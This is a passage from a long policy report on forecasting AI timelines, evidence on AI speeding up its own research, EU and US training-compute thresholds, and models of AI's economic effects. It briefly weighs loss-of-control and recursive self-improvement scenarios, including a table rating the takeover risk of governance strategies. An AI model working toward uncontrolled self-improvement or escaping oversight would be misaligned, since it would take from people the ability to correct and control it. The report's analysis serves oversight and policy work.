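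Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, predicted much earlier dates in July 2026. They expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The easier definition requires one system to pass a few tests of language, mathematics and video-game play. The harder one includes assembling a model car, so its later date partly reflects expectations about robotics.

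The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024). It asked some of them when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their answers implied a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others the same about every occupation, and the 50% date was 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, although they should be close because occupations consist of tasks. AI Impacts told both groups to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The survey is also three years old and predates reasoning models, so it is better evidence of how much wording matters than of what researchers now expect.

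The AI Futures Project relies more on models of inputs and feedback. Its scenario *AI 2027* (2025) describes a fast path. According to Naam, AI on that path would by now complete software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 it would complete tasks that take them more than a year. The group has since revised its forecasts. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that the time horizon currently doubles every 4 to 4.5 months.

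### Forecasts that missed

Early AI researchers were far too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

More recent forecasts of test scores have often been too low. In 2021, professional forecasters working for Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, expected the best model to score about 13% on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. It scored 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute has also concluded that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

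By contrast, forecasts of practical benefit have been too high. In an early 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers did some tasks with AI and some without. They expected AI to save them 24% of their time, but tasks took 19% longer with it. The effect has probably changed since. When METR (2026) repeated the experiment with later tools, tasks took 18% less time with AI for programmers from the original group and 4% less for new recruits, although both confidence intervals included zero. The true saving could be much larger, because the experiment was missing some of the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI.

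*AI 2027* looks too fast or too slow depending on the measure. Naam calculates that it overestimates, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real research tasks AI can complete. Mowshowitz judges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that AI's speed-up of AI research is several months ahead of the scenario. Both may be right, since AI could speed up research by helping people well before it can complete long tasks alone. Mowshowitz also notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, far less than METR later estimated at Anthropic.

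These few cases suggest that people underestimate benchmark scores and expect the scores to matter in practice sooner than they do. But the cases are famous partly because the errors were large, so we can't use them to estimate the average error.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

If AI speeds up AI research, each improvement could help produce the next one sooner, a process called recursive self-improvement. For this process to keep accelerating, research speed has to rise faster than the difficulty of further progress.

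Suppose that one doubling of AI capability takes 12 months and that each further doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last. If each doubling of capability also doubles the speed of research, the next two doublings take 9 months and 6.75 months. If this pattern continued forever, all the doublings would fit within 48 months, although physical limits would intervene first. If each doubling instead makes research only 1.2 times faster, the next two take 15 months and almost 19 months. AI speeds up research in both cases, but progress accelerates only in the first. Evidence that AI makes researchers faster is therefore not enough to show that progress will keep accelerating.

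The most thorough outside estimate of the overall pace is METR's assessment of Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, AI contributes about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so without it the pace would still have risen to about 1.2 times its old level.

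Observers disagree about how much AI contributed to the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Naam replies that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the change. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell exactly how much.

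Staff opinion is weaker evidence. Anthropic employees with access to the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In a broader survey by METR (2026), respondents thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026 and expected that multiple to reach 2.5 a year later. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly programmers had misjudged AI's effect in METR's experiment.

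Measures of output can also mislead. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that if coding and other work must go together in fixed proportions, and each used to take half of a researcher's time, even instant coding could only double the output of code. On those assumptions, an eightfold rise means that either researchers now use much more code for each piece of research, or much of the extra code adds little. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

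Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to measure how much of the company's AI research and development is led by AI. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work and found that Claude "led" under 1% of it in February 2026 and 26% in August, under human supervision. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated the company's data and projected near-full automation by the end of 2027, which Mowshowitz considers consistent with other methods. But the last tasks to automate may be the hardest, in which case growth could slow well before the share reaches 100%.

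In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The definition does not specify a success rate. OpenAI's November update, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that the success rate without human help on tasks of four to eight hours had risen from 13% in March to 35%. A system that fails most day-long tasks can still be useful, but it would usually fail to complete a series of them without a person to correct its mistakes. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

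People also still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra to humans, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Some said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex. One researcher's idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

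Independent tests have found the same weakness in judgement. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and the authors might have judged a rival answer to their own question too harshly.

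METR has also measured the dollar value of AI research help. It used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already fast version. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models made no real gain. The best agents were cheaper than people for small budgets, but people were better value beyond about $3,300. Both tests used models older than GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's best internal systems, so the results may already understate what AI can do.

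There is good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but much less that each gain in capability will speed up the next. According to The Indian Express, METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms in the next 12 months. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in its conclusion. Naam points out that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart predict. A self-sustaining process should eventually be visible in that measure too.

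### Planning without a date

Policymakers who can't rely on a predicted date can test a policy against several futures and keep the parts that work in most of them. In 2023 the UK Government Office for Science described five scenarios for 2030. They range from "AI disappoints", in which progress falls short of expectations, to "Advanced AI on a knife edge", in which companies embed highly capable systems in the economy before anyone can evaluate them fully. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) is closer to a set of technical forecasts, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. For example, training more government staff to test models would help in nearly all of these futures, but paying to retrain millions of office workers would be a waste if AI disappoints.

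Other scenarios start from what governments do. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes four. In the first, countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development and eventually use them. In the second, the US government races to develop advanced AI and control it worldwide. The third continues light regulation of private companies, and in the fourth countries hold one another back by threatening sabotage. The agenda rates the risks as follows:

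| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | low | low | low | medium |
| US national project | high | low | high | high |
| Light touch | high | high | medium | medium |
| Threat of sabotage | medium | low | high | medium |

"Lock-in" means a lasting harmful order, such as a stable global dictatorship. These ratings are the judgement of a team that favours a halt and expects uncontrolled superintelligence by default, so a reader who doubts that premise would fill in the first column differently. The agenda is more useful for identifying the facts each strategy depends on. For example, threats of sabotage keep the peace only while rivals can see and damage one another's AI projects. Both are easier when training needs many thousands of advanced chips, so a training method that needs fewer could undermine the arrangement.

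If-then commitments, which tie safeguards to observed capability, seem to remove the need for a date. But safeguards take time to prepare, which brings forecasting back in. Suppose that a 167-hour horizon would be dangerous and that the safeguards take six months. The trigger then has to come six months early:

trigger = 167 / 2^(6 / doubling time in months)

This gives about 88 hours if the horizon doubles every 196 days, 59 hours if it doubles every four months and 40 hours if it doubles every 89 days. A regulator who is unsure of the pace should choose the lowest figure if acting late would be much worse than acting early. METR's January suite could not reliably measure even 40 hours, so a rule like this would also require building longer tests.

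Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to tell when a model has reached a trigger. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. When an estimate is this uncertain, the choice of how to round it can determine whether the rule applies. It would be safer to require action once the plausible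 range includes the threshold.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to define tiers of systemic risk and to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Developers may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or other developers' forecasts, but they have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

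Signatories review their safety frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if they have reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. Between two annual reviews, a time horizon would grow 3.6-fold at METR's long-run rate and 17-fold at the rate since 2024, so an estimate could be badly out of date by the second review. Developers may also prefer to estimate late dates, since early ones invite scrutiny. The EU's AI Office could discourage this by comparing each developer's past estimates with what its models later did, and asking for better evidence from developers whose estimated dates were repeatedly too late.

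## Does training compute still show which models need oversight?

Training compute is still a useful early sign that a model may need oversight, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is. Regulators have to decide which models to examine before release, when there may be no capability tests to rely on. But a developer planning a training run already knows roughly how much compute the run will need. Several laws therefore use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies.

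### Why lawmakers chose compute

A model's training compute depends mainly on its number of parameters and the amount of training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this as a reason for using compute, since one threshold can replace separate limits on model size and data. The Commission accepts that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and says it may change its approach as technology evolves.

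Developers have to reserve chips before a large training run begins, so they can estimate its total compute in advance. Because few companies supply those chips, governments have some chance of noticing an undeclared run. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones. Large runs are also expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and most small companies. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and comments from Anthropic suggest that this cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

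### How to calculate it

For many language models, a simple formula is accurate enough:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so

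C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The formula assumes that a model uses all its parameters for every token, and many recent models don't. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP when only the active parameters are counted. Counting all 671 billion would make the estimate 18 times too high.

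Developers can instead estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying total chip time by the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. The Commission gives the example of an image model trained for 200,000 chip-hours. At a peak of 300 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation, this comes to about 10²³ FLOP.

When assessing whether a model presents systemic risk, the European Commission counts the computation used to update the model's parameters and to generate private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away. It excludes safety tests, failed experiments and the training of separate models that score the model's answers. Estimates need only be accurate to within 30%, so a developer could report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold.

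Outsiders' estimates of training compute have much larger errors because many developers publish neither their models' size nor the amount of training data. In such cases, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. On models whose compute was known, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For instance, it estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Qwen2.5-72B, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴. That error would have wrongly put the model above the EU's main threshold.

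### The thresholds in law

The EU AI Act uses two compute thresholds, one for general-purpose models and one for those with systemic risk. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report very large training runs, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have since combined a compute threshold with one based on the developer's revenue.

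| Rule | Training compute | Revenue test | Main consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | above 10²³ FLOP, for models that generate language, images or video | none | technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | applies since August 2025 |
| EU, systemic risk | above 10²⁵ FLOP | none | model evaluations, incident reports, cybersecurity | applies since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
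| US Executive Order 14110 | above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | none | reports to the federal government | revoked |
| California SB 53 | above 10²⁶ operations | heavier duties above $500 million a year | transparency reports; larger developers also publish a safety framework | in force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | above 10²⁶ operations | $500 million a year | safety framework and incident reports | takes effect January 2027 |

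The EU's systemic-risk threshold is a tenth of the American ones, so it covers many more models. Llama 3.1 405B is well above the EU threshold but far below California's. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which appears to end in mid-2025, has only two with estimates above 10²⁶: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Claude Opus 4, whose estimate Epoch calls speculative.

None of these numbers marks the point where models become dangerous. The Commission's draft guidelines set the lower EU threshold at 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines. The Commission raised it to 10²³ because several of the examples behind the draft were research models from universities and non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative. The final figure reflects the compute developers typically use to train a model of about a billion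 parameters on a large amount of data. Models around that size still vary widely in compute. One of the Commission's examples has 600 million parameters and took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, while another has 3.8 billion and took only 7.5 × 10²², because its developer used less than a tenth as much data.

The 10²³ FLOP threshold is also only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech isn't a general-purpose model even if it took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and a versatile model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP can still be one.

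### How Article 51 works

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP creates a legal presumption that a model has such capabilities, which the developer can try to rebut.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, often before training starts. In the same notification, it can use actual or forecast benchmark results to argue that its model won't be among the most advanced. The burden of proof is on the developer, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption, because a model with safeguards still has the capabilities that make them necessary.

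Developers just above the threshold probably have the best chance of success. The Commission's idea of the "most advanced" changes as models improve, but the threshold stays at 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that trained an equally capable model today could reasonably say that the model was years behind the frontier.

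The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria include capability evaluations, the number of users and the model's access to tools. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer can ask for reassessment six months later if it has new reasons.

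Designation can cover models that the compute threshold misses, but it can come too late. A developer has duties as soon as its model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP, but if the model is below that, the duties start only when the Commission notifies the developer of the designation. The Commission first has to notice the model, which may happen only after its weights are public.

Article 51 also requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to keep up with technology. It would do so through a delegated act, which amends technical details of a law without a full legislative process. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold in Article 51 was still 10²⁵ in early September. By then the AI Office had begun to enforce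 the rules. On 29 August it sent model developers its first formal requests for information, including questions about safety and security, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the compute threshold stable, because developers plan large training runs well in advance and need to know, when they commit the money, which duties will apply. But if the threshold no longer picks out the models that need oversight, keeping it stable gives developers certainty while applying the duties to the wrong models.

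### How many models will qualify?

Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that it thought were probably below that threshold but could not rule out. Training runs have grown quickly since that list ended, so the number of models above the threshold must be higher today.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning projected 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) makes a similar projection for the higher level. It starts from investment in the largest training run, the price of chips and the length of training, then estimates how compute will be distributed among other models. Its projections for models above 10²⁶ FLOP are:

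| Scenario | By the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off | about 10 | 61 |
| Median: past trends continue | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms and spreads to more developers | about 80 | 528 |

Epoch's scenarios differ by a factor of eight for a date that was less than two years away when it published them. They also leave out many models, because Epoch counted only "notable" ones, such as those that set a record or attract many citations, and treated versions built from one large training run as a single model. At 10²³ FLOP, Epoch knew of at least 324 models but considered only 156 notable. The omissions matter less near the frontier, where a model is more likely to be well known.

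If a specialist needs six months to review a model, one specialist would need 15 years to review 30 models and almost 118 years to review 235. As the number of models grew, a regulator with a fixed staff would have to review each one less thoroughly or raise the compute threshold.

Regulators could keep the number manageable by defining the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimated that a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest run would capture 14 to 16 new models each year. Epoch's median scenario has 11 such models in 2030. But developers would be less certain of their duties, which would depend on the size of their rivals' training runs, and rivals often keep that secret. A relative threshold would also exempt new models that are as capable as last year's frontier models, even if those were dangerous.

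### The same capability for less compute

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, through better model designs, cleaner data and more effective training. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, the amount needed after t years is

C(t) = C(0) / gᵗ

| Annual improvement | Needed now | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
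| 1.7-fold | 10²⁵ | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 3-fold | 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 6-fold | 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²² |

After three years at the fastest rate, a developer could reproduce capabilities that once required 10²⁵ FLOP of training while using less than 10²³ FLOP, the level that indicates a general-purpose model.

Published estimates cover most of this range. In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that the compute needed to match an early image classifier had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that it halved roughly every eight months for language models, or 2.8-fold a year. Their 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in early 2025 that the rate had risen to about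 fourfold. Ho and other researchers later estimated the rate from combined benchmark scores and got higher figures than in earlier work, so sixfold is fast but not absurd.

These averages may exaggerate how easily small models can catch up. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested important improvements separately on small models and could account for only a small part of the estimated gain. Most of the gain came from changes that help more at larger scale, mainly the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They concluded that small models had improved much more slowly than researchers had assumed. If that is right, developers with little compute benefit less from new methods than the table suggests, and the threshold loses its usefulness more slowly for small models. Nobody has measured the rate for dangerous capabilities.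 Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate was based on how well models predict text, which may improve at a different pace from their skill at planning a cyberattack.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what the regulator wants it to cover. Epoch assumed in its median scenario that the compute of the largest training run would grow 4.6-fold a year. Starting from Grok-3, that would give about 10²⁸ FLOP by early 2027, a thousand times the EU threshold. A regulator who wants to cover only the most advanced models should therefore raise the threshold. But a regulator worried about a fixed danger, such as a model that can guide a novice through making a virus, should lower it every year, because the compute needed for that capability keeps falling. No single compute threshold can serve both purposes for long. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities suits the first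 purpose, while much of the public concern about misuse relates to the second.

### Capability that the count misses

Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate the output of a larger one. The Commission's guidelines don't count the compute used to train the larger model, or "parent". Suppose a company uses a 400-billion-parameter model to write a trillion tokens of private training data. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Training an eight-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, including that trillion, takes another 7.2 × 10²³. The smaller model's total is about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the systemic-risk threshold, even if the parent took a thousand times as much to train. The smaller model will usually be weaker than the parent, but it may be much stronger than other models with the same training compute.

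Reinforcement learning after pre-training can also add much capability with little compute. DeepSeek used it to turn V3 into R1, a reasoning model that matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming benchmarks in January 2025. By DeepSeek's figures, this took about 147,000 chip-hours, compared with 2.8 million for V3. V3's training compute was a third of the EU threshold, and the extra training barely raised the total.

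The rule for modifying someone else's model leaves a wider gap. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does this takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold at which a new model is presumed to have systemic risk. The Commission chose a high figure to protect the many companies that make minor changes, but reinforcement learning can substantially improve a model's capabilities with little compute.

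A leading developer's most capable model may not be the one it trained with the most compute. Researchers at Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which was released about six months earlier. Reinforcement learning was giving more improvement per unit of compute than further pre-training, so OpenAI apparently applied it to a smaller model instead of waiting until it could do the same for a larger one. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute for either model, and Epoch's estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5 is rough. If the argument is correct, a compute threshold set between the two models would have missed GPT-5, the more capable one, while covering GPT-4.5. The researchers expected the drop in training compute to be temporary because reinforcement learning would soon need large amounts of compute too, and they thought GPT-6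 would probably use more than GPT-4.5.

The count also omits what happens after training. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 1,000-token answer from Llama 3.1 405B uses about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. If the user asks for 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each and keeps the best, the task uses 1,000 times as much compute, but the model's training compute is unchanged. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that with enough extra inference, a system trained on 10²⁴ FLOP might do what would otherwise need 10²⁶. Ansari presents this as a possibility, not a measurement, and the saving probably varies greatly between tasks. Repeated attempts help most when someone can easily recognise a correct answer. A software exploit can be tested by running it, but an amateur can't easily tell which of 100 laboratory protocols is right.

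### A filter or a measure of risk?

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. As Ansari summarises her argument, the relationship between training compute and risk changes, more compute does not always mean more risk, and much of the risk depends on how people use a model after training. A fixed threshold therefore burdens some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones. She recommended that regulators adjust any threshold as the field changes and combine compute with other measures.

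In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend a narrower use of compute, as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Regulators would then use capability evaluations and other evidence to decide what precautions each model needs. A crude measure is good enough for the filter because regulators correct its mistakes at the next stage. On this view, most of Hooker's examples show why compute shouldn't determine the final safeguards, a point Heim and Koessler accept.

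Epoch estimated models' training compute from their benchmark scores, with an average error of 2.2-fold. That error is small when models differ in compute by a factor of hundreds, so among ordinary language models of the same period, more compute usually means better performance. But Epoch did not apply the method to reasoning models such as o1, because they may not follow the same relationship between compute and scores. Compute can help rank models built in similar ways at around the same time, but it is much less reliable for comparing models built with different methods or in different years. A compute threshold fixed in legislation has to work across different methods and years.

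A threshold meant as a filter should be low, because a developer can show that a model above it is harmless, but a dangerous model below it might never be examined. The regulator also needs enough staff for the models that a low threshold brings in. The EU's threshold is only partly a filter. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must evaluate it, which is the closer look that Heim and Koessler want, but the developer must also meet cybersecurity requirements as soon as the model crosses the threshold, before anyone has established that it is dangerous.

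### What could replace it?

Counting users would identify models that matter because many people use them. A 2025 study led by Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes measuring a model's "reach", the number of people who interact with it directly. As CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes, companies would report monthly user numbers, which most already track. Providers with a few thousand users would be exempt, and models with millions could face additional oversight. A mediocre chatbot that slightly misleads millions of people could then count as a systemic risk, even though its capabilities alone would never qualify it.

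Adding reach as a measure is sensible for harms that grow with use, such as bias and misinformation, but it doesn't work for dangers that need only one user. Reach is zero while a developer is testing a model internally, so it can't trigger a check before release. Nobody can count the people who run an open-weight model on their own computers, either. According to the study itself, the measure would bring more companies under oversight and require regulators to learn how to monitor effects on society.

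Revenue is easy to check from a company's accounts, and a revenue threshold protects small businesses from the cost of compliance. But revenue measures past commercial success, and a start-up can raise billions of dollars from investors and train a frontier model before it sells anything. California uses revenue only to decide which developers have heavier duties, so a start-up that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations still has to publish some information about it.

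Others would regulate the developer instead of the individual model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed applying rules to companies that spend very large amounts on AI research and development. Security, internal use of AI and incident reporting are company-wide matters, so regulating them separately for each training run makes little sense. Such rules would have covered both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, regardless of their training compute. They would also cover unreleased models, such as the three whose scores METR examined at Anthropic. But they would miss a small company that distils a capable model cheaply. DeepSeek's example suggests that such companies can come close to the frontier, although DeepSeek also had a large supply of chips and its total research budget is unknown.

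Capability tests measure what regulators want to know most directly, and Article 51 already allows the Commission to use benchmarks alongside compute. A general capability score could replace compute in identifying the frontier. For example, the Commission could presume systemic risk for any model within 14 points of the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is roughly the last year of progress. That threshold would move automatically as the best score rose, and it would apply however the developer had achieved the score. But the score isn't available until a model exists, it can change with the harness, and a developer that wanted to avoid regulation would have a reason to submit a low score. Specific dangers would still need their own capability thresholds.

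Duties could also apply when someone uses a model. Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that companies already sell or operate the basic technology for 15 of them. None was adequate against a determined state running its own systems, and people who fine-tune a model can remove the controls built into it. These measures suit models that companies run for customers, because there is an operator to regulate.

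Compute is still the only one of these measures that a regulator can have for a specific model before it exists. Regulators could therefore keep using it for early notice, with a low threshold and a short form. They would then have the months of training to agree on tests and find people to run them. The expensive duties would depend on the test results. Because there are no results during training, company-wide rules would cover security in that period. Regulators would still need another way to identify models below the threshold that are worth testing, such as public benchmark scores or reports from the companies that host them.

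## How would advanced AI affect growth and work?

Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy range from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to growth so fast that output doubles every few years. Retraining programmes would be a sensible response to the first but very inadequate for the second. Data from 2026 fit the slower forecasts better, but the economy has only begun to use AI, so these data are weak evidence about what would happen if AI could do most jobs.

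Economic models of AI's impact start from assumptions about which tasks AI can do (capability), how much cheaper it is than a person (cost), how many firms use it and how soon (adoption), and what else production needs that AI doesn't speed up, such as human approval or electricity (bottlenecks). Economists use these assumptions to calculate growth, wages and employment, which can move in different directions. For instance, output can rise while wages fall if most of the extra income goes to the owners of the AI systems.

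### Adding up the tasks

In a task-based model, the economy is a long list of tasks, and AI makes some of them cheaper. The best-known example is by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who circulated it in 2024 and published it as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a rule that holds approximately when the changes are small:

productivity gain ≈ share of the economy affected × average cost saving

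Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could help with about 20% of the work in the US economy. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that work within ten years, which is 4.6% of the total. Experiments with early AI tools suggested that they cut labour costs by 27%. Labour makes up only a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the overall saving is about 14.4%, and

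0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66%

This figure is the ten-year gain in total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from given quantities of labour and capital. It amounts to less than 0.07% a year. US productivity has grown by an average of about 2% a year since 1947, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, which also reports Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise GDP by 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade.

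Several of these inputs now look too low. The 27% saving came from people using early tools for writing and customer service, whereas agents can now complete some tasks that take a person hours. The 23% came from research on computer vision, where a firm often had to pay for its own system. A general-purpose model avoids much of that cost. The first row below is Acemoglu's estimate, and the others are results from the same formula with higher inputs.

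| Share of the economy affected | Cost saving | Gain over ten years | Added growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07 points |
| 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.28 points |
| 20% | 30% | 6% | 0.58 points |
| 40% | 30% | 12% | 1.1 points |

In the last row, productivity growth would rise by more than half, which would make for a remarkable decade but fall far short of explosive growth. The formula becomes less accurate as the changes grow. If people can't easily substitute the cheaper tasks for the others, the cheaper tasks shrink as a share of total costs, and further savings on them raise productivity less.

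*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes Acemoglu's low estimate of AI's effect on productivity by going through the four ways he says AI could raise it. His estimate includes the automation of more tasks and help with tasks that people still do. It leaves out improvements in work that machines already do, as well as entirely new tasks and products. Acemoglu's answer on new tasks is that nobody yet knows what they will be. That is a fair reason not to estimate their value, but leaving them out has the same effect as assuming they will be worth nothing.

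### When the slowest step sets the pace

Bottleneck models start from the fact that most work consists of steps that depend on one another. If AI speeds up a share s of a worker's time by a factor of k, and the worker still has to do everything else at the old pace, output rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

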